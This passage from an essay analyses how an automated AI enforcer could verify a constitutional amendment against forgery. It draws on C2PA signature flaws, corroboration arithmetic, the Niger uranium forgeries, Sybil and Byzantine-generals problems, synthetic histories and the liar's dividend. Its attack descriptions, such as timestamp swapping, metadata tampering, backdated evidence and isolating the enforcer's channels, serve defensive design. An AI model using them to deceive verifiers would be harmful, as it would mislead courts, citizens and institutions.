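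The problem lasted well into the next year. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) ran a picture from the case through two C2PA-certified validators. Adobe's reported a valid signature, while Verifieddit reported an invalid one, and neither mentioned the revocation. They date the revocation to November 2025, though PetaPixel's account suggests it had taken effect by late September. In August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* reported that the service was still disabled.

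As with the Covid certificates for Mickey Mouse, nobody needed to steal a key, because a legitimate device signed something it should not have. The remedy again hurt honest users. Nikon had to tell photographers that they could no longer use their credentials as proof of provenance. Timestamps could not restore trust in the genuine pictures, since the flaw had existed from the day the service began and no signature predated it.

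Suppose someone discovered in 2030 that the assembly's camera had a flaw like this and would sign anything. Revoking its certificate would remove a piece of evidence for every vote it had recorded, including the vote for a real amendment in force since 2026. The enforcer should save its reasons for accepting each amendment, so that it can work out whether the remaining evidence is enough.

### What else the security analysis found

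Golaszewski and colleagues wrote the most thorough independent criticism of C2PA. Most of them are at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works for the NSA. In 2025 the NSA issued *Content Credentials* with other agencies, guidance that presents the technology as a way to establish where media came from.

By their account, C2PA promises only two security properties: a validator will detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the protected parts of the file. They argue that any such system needs three more properties. The camera and the validator should agree on when the file was signed, certified validators should agree with each other, and a validator should detect a change anywhere in the file. They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five.

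C2PA never promised the last three, but a validator that ignores revocation also defeats the two things C2PA did promise, because it will accept a new manifest and file from anyone with a stolen key.

C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. Its specification allows only one method, in which the validator queries the certificate authority about a particular certificate, and the authority may learn whose pictures somebody is examining. The specification forbids the validator from downloading a list of all revoked certificates and searching it privately, although Golaszewski and colleagues point out that this method is better for privacy. An enforcer has no reason to hide that it is examining parliament's recordings, so it can check for revocation every time.

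The timestamps have a subtler flaw. Golaszewski and colleagues used formal methods, describing the exchange of messages mathematically and analyzing it for ways the parties could end up disagreeing. According to their technical paper, the camera and the validator can fail to agree on the timestamp. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. The validators displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original.

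An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so replacing a file's timestamp with a new one from that authority should make the file look newer, not older. That could be enough to mislead an enforcer, because a three-year-old recording of 214 members approving something else could appear to date from last Sunday. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting a timestamped statement inside the signed data, where nobody can swap it. Parliament could also have the speaker read out the date and bill number before each vote, so that the recording includes both.

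C2PA lets a signer exclude some data from the hash so that a photographer can later delete details such as the location of a confidential source. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put the location in this unprotected data. The researchers changed the location in a signed picture, and a certified validator did not detect the change and displayed the false location. An enforcer should read only the data that the hash covers, just as it should read only the signed bytes of a PDF.

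Expired certificates can cause the opposite error, in which a genuine file fails validation. The office of Arizona's secretary of state, which runs the state's elections, published signed media in a pilot of C2PA. One of its images passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep records of federal elections for 22 months, which is longer than the image's credentials lasted, and a constitutional amendment may matter for a century. An enforcer would therefore need to validate the recording when it arrived and keep the result in the same regularly renewed archive as the gazettes.

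C2PA certification does not guarantee that a product handles these cases correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues say the certification program relies largely on companies' reports about their own products and does not examine the source code. Young and colleagues describe the same program as a transparent process that helps make provenance signals technically robust. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success. Neal Krawetz, the second author of the Golaszewski study, has criticized C2PA since at least 2024. The contradictory results for the Nikon picture are hard to reconcile with Young and colleagues' description.

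The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, adopted some of Golaszewski and colleagues' suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns, and C2PA does not appear to have published a detailed reply. The researchers call the system promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

An enforcer is in a better position than a newspaper reader because its designers control the validator. They can make it check revocation every time, trust only parliament's certificate, ignore unprotected data and use a single version of the specification. These choices would avoid most of the failures reported in the study. They would not help if parliament's own camera signed a false recording.

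### Linking credentials to watermarks

Young and colleagues are more optimistic about C2PA, but only under fairly narrow conditions. In their hypothetical example, a company such as Microsoft generates an image online, signs it in a secure data center, adds a watermark, computes a fingerprint and stores a copy of the manifest in a database. The watermark and the fingerprint both lead to that copy, so losing the attached manifest does not matter much.

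Each method can give several results. For example, the manifest may match the file, fail to match it or be missing, and the watermark may be readable but lead to a manifest that is no longer in the database. Young and colleagues identified 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce. Only 20 of them justified high confidence that the file was unchanged and that the statements were the signer's own.

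All 20 combinations fall into two groups. In the first, the attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file. In the second, the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. A fingerprint alone is never enough. The proportion of 20 in 60 doesn't measure how often the method will succeed, because some combinations are far more common than others. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable signal until more people adopt C2PA.

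In both groups, the confidence comes from an exact hash match, and the watermark only helps to find the manifest. A clip of the vote that a website has compressed will therefore not qualify, because its hash will be different even if its watermark leads to the right manifest. This is only a small inconvenience for an enforcer, who can use the manifest to identify the original recording and request it from the archive.

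Young and colleagues' procedure stops without looking for a watermark if the attached manifest is valid and matches the file. Nemecek and colleagues' misleading images, signed with a recognized certificate, would therefore pass. Young and colleagues rely on the signer to prevent this. When Microsoft has both generated and signed a file online, it can also vouch for the manifest's statements. An enforcer examining a recording from a less reliable signer should always perform both checks, because the extra computation would be trivial compared with the harm of a false amendment.

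### Secure hardware

Credentials are harder to trust on footage from a camera in a chamber than on an image from a data center. Young and colleagues conclude that high confidence isn't feasible when an ordinary offline camera adds the credentials, because its owner can tamper with the software. They recommend secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that keep the key and run the signing program where even the owner can't interfere. Modern phones already come fairly close, since they can report cryptographically whether the expected program is running unmodified. Personal computers are much worse, because their administrators can change almost any program.

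An enclave protects the signing key, but it signs whatever reaches it. In a parliament, video might travel from the camera through a mixing desk to a computer that compresses and signs it. A technician who controlled the mixing desk could substitute another video, and an enclave in the computer would sign it. The signing chip therefore needs to be in the camera, next to the sensor, although the Nikon case shows that a camera can still have other flaws.

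Version 2.3 of the specification lets a certificate indicate how secure the signing device is. An enforcer could accept only the highest security level for amendments and treat anything lower as a reason to look for more evidence.

Data centers have many technical protections, but Young and colleagues think the most important one is having administrators who are motivated to run the service properly and can be trusted to do so. A president seeking an illegal third term might appoint the administrators of parliament's signing service. The service would then lose this protection, even though every signature would still look valid.

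They also expect that advanced adversaries, such as nation states, will be able to undermine even the best available implementations of credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. They do not claim that this would be easy. A foreign intelligence service would still have to break into parliament's systems or find a new flaw, but a government that already runs those systems would not.

### Who signs official recordings

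No parliament appears to routinely publish signed recordings of its votes. The closest examples are small or come from other kinds of institution.

Arizona's program was a pilot. The French public broadcaster France Télévisions publishes its 1 p.m. and 8 p.m. news programs with C2PA signatures, according to IPTC, an organization that sets technical standards for the news media. An enforcer could use the signatures to confirm that a bulletin about a vote came from the broadcaster, but the bulletin would still be a journalist's account.

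In May 2026, the UK Cabinet Office was asked what the government's communication service was doing to authenticate official media cryptographically. The minister's answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Disinformation* (2026), mentioned AI tools, verification systems and "third-party brand safety tools" but did not mention cryptographic signatures. Two companies, Arbor Media and Castlabs (2026), announced in June that they would offer credentials and watermarks to parliaments, governments and courts. Their press release does not establish that anyone has bought these products.

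### What the law requires

Most laws on provenance concern AI-made content. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. In their January 2026 review of the law, Young and colleagues wrote that the duty would begin in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

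A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how companies can comply. According to IPTC (2026), signatories commit to giving the public free tools to check whether their systems made a given file. An enforcer could use these tools to look for watermarks from the major European and American generators. The code also encourages signatories to consider relevant standards for describing a file's origin, which IPTC takes to include C2PA.

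The Act's labeling requirement has an exception for text on matters of public interest that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify. A media company may therefore lawfully publish an AI-written news report about a vote without labeling it. An enforcer shouldn't conclude from a missing label that a person wrote the report or that any reporter was in the chamber.

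China requires labels on AI-generated content and prohibits people from removing them. However, *Visual Attribution Limits* found that FFmpeg removed the tags specified in a Chinese labeling standard when it processed a video, unless the user asked to keep them. South Korea's law, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when realistic images, voices or videos are AI-made.

California's AI Transparency Act, as Young and colleagues described it in January, goes further. From August 2026, providers of generative AI must put a hidden disclosure in their output that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues think permanence is unachievable because sophisticated attackers can remove even the best watermarks. From January 2027, large online platforms must preserve and display certain provenance data where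 feasible, which might prevent some of the accidental losses that FFmpeg causes. But Young and colleagues warn that the wording may also lead platforms to display older, unsigned kinds of metadata that anyone can edit.

All of these duties fall on companies, so a forger who runs an open model on a private computer can ignore them. The duties may reduce the number of casual fakes that an enforcer receives, but they do little to stop someone who is already willing to commit a serious crime to change a constitution.

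For an enforcer, the more useful laws would require public bodies to sign their genuine recordings. Young and colleagues mention bills that would make state agencies add provenance data to all the media they publish, but list none that has passed. The nearest law in force is California's act, which will require new cameras, phones and voice recorders for sale in the state to give users the option of including provenance data from January 1, 2028. This should make signing devices common and cheap, including for opposition members who want to record a vote themselves.

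## Corroboration and the independence of sources

Parliament's camera, its journal and the gazette office can each sign something false, so an enforcer should not rely on any one of them alone. The obvious remedy is corroboration, or support from a second source that would probably not report the same thing if the claim were false. If parliament's log, the gazette and the public broadcaster all report 214 votes for the amendment, it seems unlikely that all three are wrong.

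The argument depends on four premises:

1. The sources are independent.
2. An attacker cannot reach enough of them.
3. The enforcer can tell who is speaking.
4. A genuine amendment would leave traces in all of them.

Sources are independent if, when the amendment is false, one source's mistake does not make the same mistake in another more likely. Good independent sources still agree often, because they observe the same events. Two newspapers that both copy the vote count from the gazette are not independent, even if they are rivals.

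### How much agreement is worth

Suppose only 1 in 1,000 claimed amendments is genuine, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. Each of three sources reports a genuine amendment 99% of the time and a false one 2% of the time. A report from one source is therefore 0.99 / 0.02 = 49.5 times as likely if the amendment is genuine as if it is false. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds. If the sources are independent, three reports multiply the odds three times:

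(1 / 999) × 49.5³ ≈ 121

The odds are now 121 to 1 in favor of the amendment, a probability of about 99.2%.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a common cause, such as an order from the president's office, makes all three sources report a false amendment. This raises the chance of three false reports from 8 in a million (0.02³) to slightly over 1%. A genuine amendment still produces three reports about 97% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for the three reports is about 97, and the probability that the amendment is genuine falls to about 8.8%.

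Adding more sources of the same kind barely changes this result. The chance that every source reports the amendment is at most 1 if it is genuine and at least 0.01 if it is false, as long as the common cause reaches them all. The combined likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 / 0.01 = 100, which would give a probability of about 9.1% that the amendment is genuine.

| Sources that all report the amendment | Probability if independent | Probability with a 1% common cause |
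|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 71% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 8.8% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 8.3% |

The probability in the last column eventually falls because all ten sources would report a genuine amendment only about 90% of the time.

To be 90% confident on the word of these three sources, the enforcer would need the chance of a common cause to be no more than about 1 in 10,000. Such a low number would be hard to justify. Hackers may rarely control three institutions at once, but the enforcer needs to know how often they do so when a false amendment has appeared, and someone who can corrupt all three sources is more likely than most people to try to pass one off.

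A source that the common cause can't affect provides much stronger corroboration. If a fourth source has the same error rates but does not follow the president's orders, its agreement raises the probability from 8.8% to about 83%. A fifth source that is independent of all the others raises it to 99.6%. The enforcer's rules must also let such a source count. The Polymarket bet on Myrnohrad, for example, named a second map but allowed its use only if the first was unavailable.

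### The Niger uranium papers

Intelligence agencies have long known that several reports may have a single origin, a problem called circular reporting. Yet they were slow to recognize it in the case of forged papers about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq.

In October 2001 the CIA circulated a foreign intelligence service's report that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. Press reports widely identified the service as Italian, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. A second report, in February 2002, gave what it called the verbatim text of the agreement. Nine days later, CIA analysts wrote that all the information about the agreement came from one foreign service and that they were trying to find out whether anyone could corroborate it. A chronology in the Office of the Vice President's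 *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal* (2003) records this warning.

Other governments then seemed to provide corroboration. In September 2002 Britain published a claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. When the CIA raised doubts, Britain replied that it had supporting evidence but did not share it. In November a French official told the US State Department that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. On January 28, 2003, President George W. Bush cited the British claim in the State of the Union address.

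The following week, the CIA rightly asked another foreign service for a copy of the contract and for confirmation that its information had not come from some other country's service. The service replied that it had no copy but that its information was of "national origin". The Senate Intelligence Committee blacked out the service's name in the detailed timeline it published in July 2004. On March 4 the United States learned that France had based its initial assessment on the same papers the Americans had, and according to the CIA's chronology, the French seemed embarrassed.

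If France believed the forged papers, it would have reported an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium whether or not there had been one. In that case, its agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed anyone's mind.

A service can honestly call its information national if its own officers obtained it, even when another service has obtained the same forgery. An Italian journalist received copies of these papers from a source who wanted 15,000 euros for them, and took them to the US embassy in Rome on October 9, 2002, to have them authenticated. A forger who sells to several customers can create several sources that each believe they did their own work. An enforcer should therefore ask every source for the document or observation behind its report, and count sources that rely on the same document as one.

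The CIA made a more subtle mistake about the papers. Its analysts did not ask for copies in October because they believed they already had the text. They were right that the papers were not a second source, but a copy of the original can contain evidence that a transcript omits. A State Department analyst noticed an odd embassy stamp on the papers. The same stamp was on another paper in the package, which described a military campaign against the world's major powers by countries including both Iraq and Iran. The CIA received copies in January, and a translation in February that lost some of the signs of forgery. The committee's *Niger Conclusions* criticize the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) for not examining the papers carefully after the State Department had warned them. An enforcer should keep the original file, not only a model's summary of it.

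The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, asked the United States for its evidence on January 6 and received the papers on February 4. Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team, needed only hours and a few Google searches to be sure they were forged, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). In a transcript published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, an IAEA inspector recalls that it took months to obtain the dozen pages and a couple of hours to see that they were wrong.

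VOA reported that the IAEA compared the papers' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government, and discussed the claims with Iraq and Niger. One letter was dated October 2000 but written on the stationery of a 1980s military government. CNN (2003) reported that it bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. CNN's sources also called the supposed signature of Niger's president "childlike". Another paper gave the date of a meeting as Wednesday, July 7, 2000, but that day was a Friday.

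A forger with a language model would probably get the stationery and the weekday right, so the most lasting lesson from the IAEA's method is to obtain evidence the forger did not supply, as the agency did with the genuine letters. But Niger, the supposed seller, may not have had a proper chance to examine the contract. Two officials there told reporters that their government had never seen the papers until the reporters handed them copies, according to The Irish Times' *No answers to questions on blatant forgeries that helped spur Iraq war*.

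Some of the reporting was independent of the forgeries. Britain said it had other intelligence, and in 2004 an official inquiry led by Lord Butler found that Britain's wider claim about Africa was well founded. A former US ambassador had visited Niger for the CIA in February 2002. A former prime minister of Niger told him that he knew of no contract but thought an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss uranium in 1999. The US government counted this conversation as the second of "two streams of reporting" when it briefed the IAEA, although the conversation did little to confirm a sale.

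On March 11 the CIA accepted in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) that the papers were not authentic. Three days earlier, the DIA had argued that the IAEA was dismissing the attempted purchases largely because of one set of documents, and that the United States had other information it had not shared with the IAEA. That information included the ambassador's report and a fax, found on a Somali businessman, that did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger. Such items may have looked like corroboration while people believed the contract was real, but they were weak without it. In June the CIA concluded that the remaining reports were not enough to show that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. An enforcer that discovers a forgery should also reassess all the other evidence afresh, because the forgery may have influenced how the enforcer interpreted that evidence.

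### One attacker with many names

In the Niger case, the agencies knew they were dealing with two countries, France and Britain. An enforcer that takes evidence from the public may not know whether a thousand statements come from a thousand people. Douceur studied this problem in computer networks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). In a Sybil attack, one participant pretends to be many. Douceur proved that unless a trusted authority certifies identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

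Without such an authority, a computer can test whether strangers are distinct only by setting tasks that one participant could not do alone. It might send each of them a different mathematical puzzle that takes an ordinary machine a minute to solve, and allow only a minute for the answers. It must send all the puzzles at the same time, or a single machine could solve one, take a new name and solve the next. Even then, an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 50 participants.

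A legislative chamber provides a better version of this test. One person can't occupy two seats, so if 214 people are counted standing at the same moment, they must be 214 different people. If they came to a desk one at a time during the day, a few people could return in different clothes and be counted again. Even a simultaneous count, however, does not prove that the people standing are members of parliament.

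Douceur showed that letting trusted witnesses vouch for new ones also fails. If the enforcer accepts anyone whom five accepted witnesses vouch for, five dishonest witnesses can introduce as many invented people as they like. Fewer than five attackers are enough if they have the resources to pose as five.

Only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person that nobody gets two certificates, and the authority has to discover and revoke stolen ones. This is manageable for 300 members of parliament, whose names and faces are public long before the vote, but much harder for people who say they were standing outside the parliament building.

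Douceur also warns designers about depending on an authority without realizing it. One storage network identified computers by their internet addresses and so relied on the organizations that assign them. A change in how those organizations assigned addresses could have made the network insecure. An enforcer that counted every news website as a separate source would be assuming that web domains are hard to get, but anyone can register a hundred of them cheaply. It should treat unregistered witnesses as leads to investigate and give their number almost no weight.

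### False histories

Contradictions exposed the Niger papers, but a more ambitious attacker would fabricate evidence that fits together. In *On the Horizon* (2022), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, calls this a compositional deepfake. The attacker would combine several fakes with real events, and perhaps staged ones, to create what Horvitz calls a synthetic history.

For the term-limit amendment, the plan might include a television interview from January in which a member proposes the change, committee minutes from March, and a furious speech by an opponent in April. When the fake vote appeared in May, it would seem like the natural end of a long process. The enforcer might count the interview, the minutes and the speech as three confirmations. But one person planned all of them, so their agreement shows only that the planner made them consistent.

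An attacker can create the early items afterwards and backdate them. An append-only log would expose this, because the items would be missing from the earlier entries. Horvitz also describes publishing the false item early and drawing attention to it later, which a log would not expose. In November 2021 a false claim about American-funded biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine appeared in an obscure place on YouTube. When Russia invaded in February 2022, ten news sites that Russia controlled or strongly influenced all cited it as a known finding from the year before. Because the date was real, the claim looked less like an excuse for the invasion.

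An attacker who can't predict events can quietly publish several versions and later delete those that don't fit. A log would preserve the deleted versions, unless the attacker logged only their hashes and revealed only the version that fit. An early timestamp should therefore count for little until the source has disclosed everything else it logged at the time.

Horvitz was writing about a future danger, and the claim about laboratories did not need a deepfake. A long false history is also difficult to maintain, because every added item must be consistent with real events, such as the dates parliament sat and where its members were traveling. The enforcer has the advantage of choosing what to check after the forger has finished. It could ask for the building's entry records from the day of the vote, or the invoice for the members' lunch. A forger who controls only the gazette and the broadcaster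 will probably not have prepared those.

A missing record can be strong evidence that an amendment is not genuine. In the earlier example, two independent reports gave a 71% probability that the amendment was genuine. If a third source would report a genuine amendment 99% of the time but has no record of this one, the probability falls to about 2.4%. This inference holds only if the 99% figure is realistic. If parliament's archive usually publishes its records six weeks late, the lack of a record in the first week is almost no evidence. An attacker might also have deleted the record of a real vote, so a rule that every source must agree would let anyone who controls one source block an amendment.

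Horvitz expects some attackers to cause a power cut or a communications failure so that nobody can check the facts in time. The deception then only has to last until it has served its purpose, for example by getting a president onto the ballot.

### Getting the machines to agree

An enforcer that runs as many copies also needs those copies to reach the same conclusion. If half of the police and military robots in MacAskill's version accepted the amendment and half did not, they might fight each other over whether the president had to leave.

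*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is the classic analysis of such disagreements. In its example, a commanding general orders several lieutenants to attack or retreat. The officers can communicate only by messenger, and some of them, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

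With three generals, a single traitor can make agreement impossible. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says the order was to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so can't tell which is true.

In "The Byzantine Generals Problem", Lamport and his co-authors proved that with ordinary messages, loyal generals can reliably agree on an order only if they make up more than two-thirds of all the generals, so coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. With four generals and one traitor, for example, each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three reports. If the orders carry signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors,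 because a lieutenant can no longer misreport what the commander wrote.

An enforcer could use a Byzantine generals algorithm, with the gazette's feed as the commander and the copies of the AI as the lieutenants. A compromised feed might report 214 votes to some copies and 190 to others, or some working copies might read a page just before a correction and others just after it. The algorithm would make the working copies settle on the same number, as long as not too many machines were faulty.

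That number may still be false. Lamport and colleagues say that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values and that their method ensures only that all processors use "the same input value". If the feed reports 214 votes to every copy, the copies will agree on 214 immediately, even if there was no vote.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" recommends several input devices for important data, such as several radars in a missile defense system. The gazette, the parliamentary website and the state broadcaster may look like three independent sources, but a single order could corrupt all of them. The paper's method for ordinary messages works only if more than two-thirds of participants are loyal, so designers must estimate how many traitors to expect. A system of 100 participants can cope with 33 traitors, so a Sybil attacker, who poses as many participants, can defeat it by obtaining 34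 places. The method also assumes that each recipient knows who sent a message, which a Sybil attack makes uncertain.

### Asking the members

The enforcer can check the vote more directly by asking the people who supposedly cast it. Each member knows how they voted, and 300 people are harder to corrupt than three institutions.

Suppose 190 members voted for the amendment and an insider changed the record to 214 by marking 24 other members as supporters. If the enforcer questions 20 of the 214 at random, it has about a 92% chance of reaching at least one of the 24. A machine could easily question all 214, which would raise the chance to 100% if every member could be reached and answered truthfully. The enforcer should ask members how they voted before telling them what the record shows, so that they don't simply agree with it.

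These questions would stop a corrupt clerk or an outsider with a forged gazette, because neither controls what the members say. A government can bribe or threaten the members, but to defend the false count of 214, it would need all 24 wrongly marked members to keep lying for as long as the enforcer kept asking. If it had invented the whole vote, it would need at least 200 members to lie. A president with that much influence could probably have won a real vote. Whether a vote under threat is valid is a legal question that comparing records can't answer.

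Answers should count for more when they go against the speaker's interests. In December 2002 Niger's president, prime minister and mines minister all denied selling uranium to Iraq. The denials were true but weak evidence, since a government that had broken UN sanctions would have said the same. The president's allies would similarly confirm a helpful amendment whether or not it had passed. An opposition leader who says "we lost the vote" is much more convincing.

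In the Niger case, a US Navy report claimed in November 2002 that uranium for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin. The report included the name and telephone numbers of a businessman who was willing to talk about the deal, but no one called him. The CIA's operations staff told the Senate Intelligence Committee that "no one even thought to do that". An enforcer's designers can program it to make such calls automatically.

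The harder problem is that members may change their minds. If the enforcer requires 200 members to confirm their votes, 15 of the 214 supporters can undo a genuine amendment by refusing to confirm on Monday how they voted on Sunday. That would turn the inquiry into a second vote, which the constitution does not mention. If the enforcer instead treats silence as confirmation, a government can get a forged amendment accepted by keeping members silent. A reasonable compromise is to give members a fixed period to report that their vote was recorded falsely, and to suspend that period if the enforcer can't reach them. The enforcer should then investigate their complaints instead of just subtracting their votes.

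### Observers in the chamber

An observer can help even if the members are afraid to speak. On December 17, 2002, a US official visited two warehouses in Benin to look for the uranium and saw only bales of cotton. The visit provided independent evidence because the forger of the Niger papers did not control what was in the warehouses. But the official had no radiation detector, and something might have been hidden under the cotton. The report on the visit did not appear until February 10, after Bush's speech, because a coup in Ivory Coast and unrest in Liberia had kept the responsible office busy.

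Observers of a parliamentary vote should be able to recognize the members, and should count the votes themselves, since observers who all write down the speaker's total are only one source. They should stay until the session ends in case the speaker annuls the vote. They also need a way to report that doesn't pass through parliament's network.

Horvitz recommends having trusted reporters at the scene and protecting citizens who record events with cameras that certify the time and place. Several people filming separately could provide independent evidence, but Horvitz warns that an attacker might fabricate recordings that seem to come from several citizens' phones. An enforcer should therefore register its observers before the session and give their reports more weight than those of strangers who come forward later.

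Foreign observers are especially useful because a president's order doesn't bind them, so they could be the additional source that raised the probability from 8.8% to 83% in the earlier calculation. But their reports may still share a common cause. Observers from three allied countries might all be told to support the president, or, like France and the United States, rely on the same document without knowing it. It would be better to choose observers from governments that disagree about the president, and to collect their counts before they speak to each other. No single foreign government should have a veto, because a hostile one could then block constitutional changes.

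With observers in place, neither an outsider nor a clerk could invent a vote without contradicting them. A government could shut them out, which would suggest that it lacked a majority, since a government with a genuine majority could easily prove it by opening the gallery. But some governments with genuine majorities would refuse on principle, because many people would reasonably object to foreigners having any role in a change to their constitution. Domestic observers from opposing parties would be more acceptable, though they would also be easier to intimidate.

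### Time for denials

Asking members and collecting observers' reports take time, so the enforcer should wait before acting. The Polish government denied the false mobilization report within minutes, but denials usually take longer when the false record is not public.

The Niger papers reached the US embassy in Rome on October 9, 145 days before the IAEA reported that they were forgeries. The IAEA did not have them for the first 118 of those days, so a four-month waiting period that began when the embassy received them would have been almost over before the IAEA could examine them. The waiting period for a constitutional amendment should therefore begin only when the complete text, the list of votes and the other evidence are available to everyone who might object.

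A lack of objections at the end of the objection period is reassuring only if people were able to object. Lamport and colleagues faced a similar problem, because a traitor can disrupt a system by sending nothing. They set a time limit, after which a machine treats a message as missing. This requires a known maximum delivery time and clocks that roughly agree. If an objector's internet connection may be down for a month, a week without hearing from them doesn't show that they have no objection.

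The enforcer could ask opposition parties, the bar association and registered observers to send a short signed message every day confirming that they are free to object. If too many messages stopped, the enforcer would pause the waiting period. A government might force people to keep sending them, so each person could also have a second key to use when forced. The signature would look normal to a guard, but the enforcer would recognize that it came from the second key. This would work only if the government did not learn which key was which.

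A waiting period stops most outsiders, because the institution they impersonate will notice and object. It stops an insider if someone reads the changed record carefully, but in Nigeria that took months. It helps against a government only to the extent that members and observers can still reach the enforcer.

### When a government controls every channel

If all the enforcer's computers are in the capital and every connection passes through government-controlled equipment, the government can supply the gazette, the parliamentary log and a recording of the session. It can also connect the enforcer's calls to people imitating the members, block the real members and invent messages from the observers. If it can obtain their signing keys too, the enforcer may receive the same evidence for a false amendment as for a genuine one.

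The evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that the amendment is genuine remains 1 in 1,000. A more intelligent AI would do no better, because it would have no difference to detect. It would be like the lieutenant who receives identical messages whether the commander or the other lieutenant is the traitor. It would have to accept both genuine and false amendments or reject both, and with prior odds of 1 to 999 it should reject both.

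The enforcer can follow that rule only if it knows it may be cut off. It could require at least one confirmation that the government could not have produced, such as a message signed with a key that has always been in another country. Copies of the enforcer in several countries would have more ways to reach members and observers, and a Byzantine generals algorithm could help the copies agree on what to do. However, the countries that hosted them would gain some power over the constitution.

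Complete control is hard to maintain, because the 300 members have relatives and staff, and some will travel abroad. So the enforcer should be willing to reopen a decision if a member flees the country two years later and testifies that there was no vote. But by then the president might have filled parliament with supporters, who could pass a genuine amendment with the same wording as the false one.

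## Making a genuine act look forged

Now suppose that 214 of the 300 members really did vote on Sunday to change the term limit, and that every record of the vote is accurate. An attacker who wants to keep the old rule in force can still succeed by persuading the enforcer that the evidence is forged, or by making it too doubtful to act on. The attacker might be a rival candidate or a hostile foreign government if the amendment lets the president run again, and would probably be the president if it shortens the president's term.

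A blocker can call the genuine evidence fake, alter it slightly so that software labels it AI-made, plant forgeries beside it, or cut off a source whose confirmation the enforcer requires. Any of these could cause a false rejection, and they are often easier than forging an amendment because none involves inventing a vote.

### The liar's dividend

Calling a real recording fake requires no technology, as MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019) points out. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron argue that deepfakes make it easier for liars to avoid accountability for things that are true, a benefit they named the liar's dividend. According to a review in Jotwell, they think educating the public about deepfakes makes this worse, because a skeptical public will be "primed to doubt" genuine recordings.

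Lawfare gives the example of the Access Hollywood tape, in which Donald Trump boasted about grabbing women. When the tape came out in 2016, Trump struggled to defend his words. A year later he suggested the recording was fake or manipulated.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which is about the International Criminal Court, argues that a claim of fakery can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges. An opponent of the amendment who called the video of the vote fake would similarly benefit if the enforcer was still examining it when the deadline for candidates passed.

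### Experiments on false claims of fakery

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether the liar's dividend exists in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some read about it and others watched the video. The researchers then showed some participants an invented reply in which the politician falsely called the evidence fake. In one version, the politician also said that nobody can know what is true any more, and in the other, the politician accused political opponents of spreading the story.

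The table shows how much each reply raised support for the politician compared with saying nothing. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Effects around 0.2 count as medium-sized in this field.

| Evidence and date | "Nobody can know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
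| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 text group, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. In another experiment, claiming the story was fake worked 0.10 standard deviations better than apologizing, but not clearly better than a plain denial. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from denying the story.

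For an enforcer, belief matters more than popularity, and the evidence on belief is mixed. In one of the November 2022 experiments, the share of readers who thought the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. The earlier experiments found no clear effect on belief, perhaps because their question was vaguer.

False denials mostly failed against video, so parliaments should film their votes if these results still hold. But the experiments predate today's video generators, and a newer experiment had a different result. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words (*Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake.

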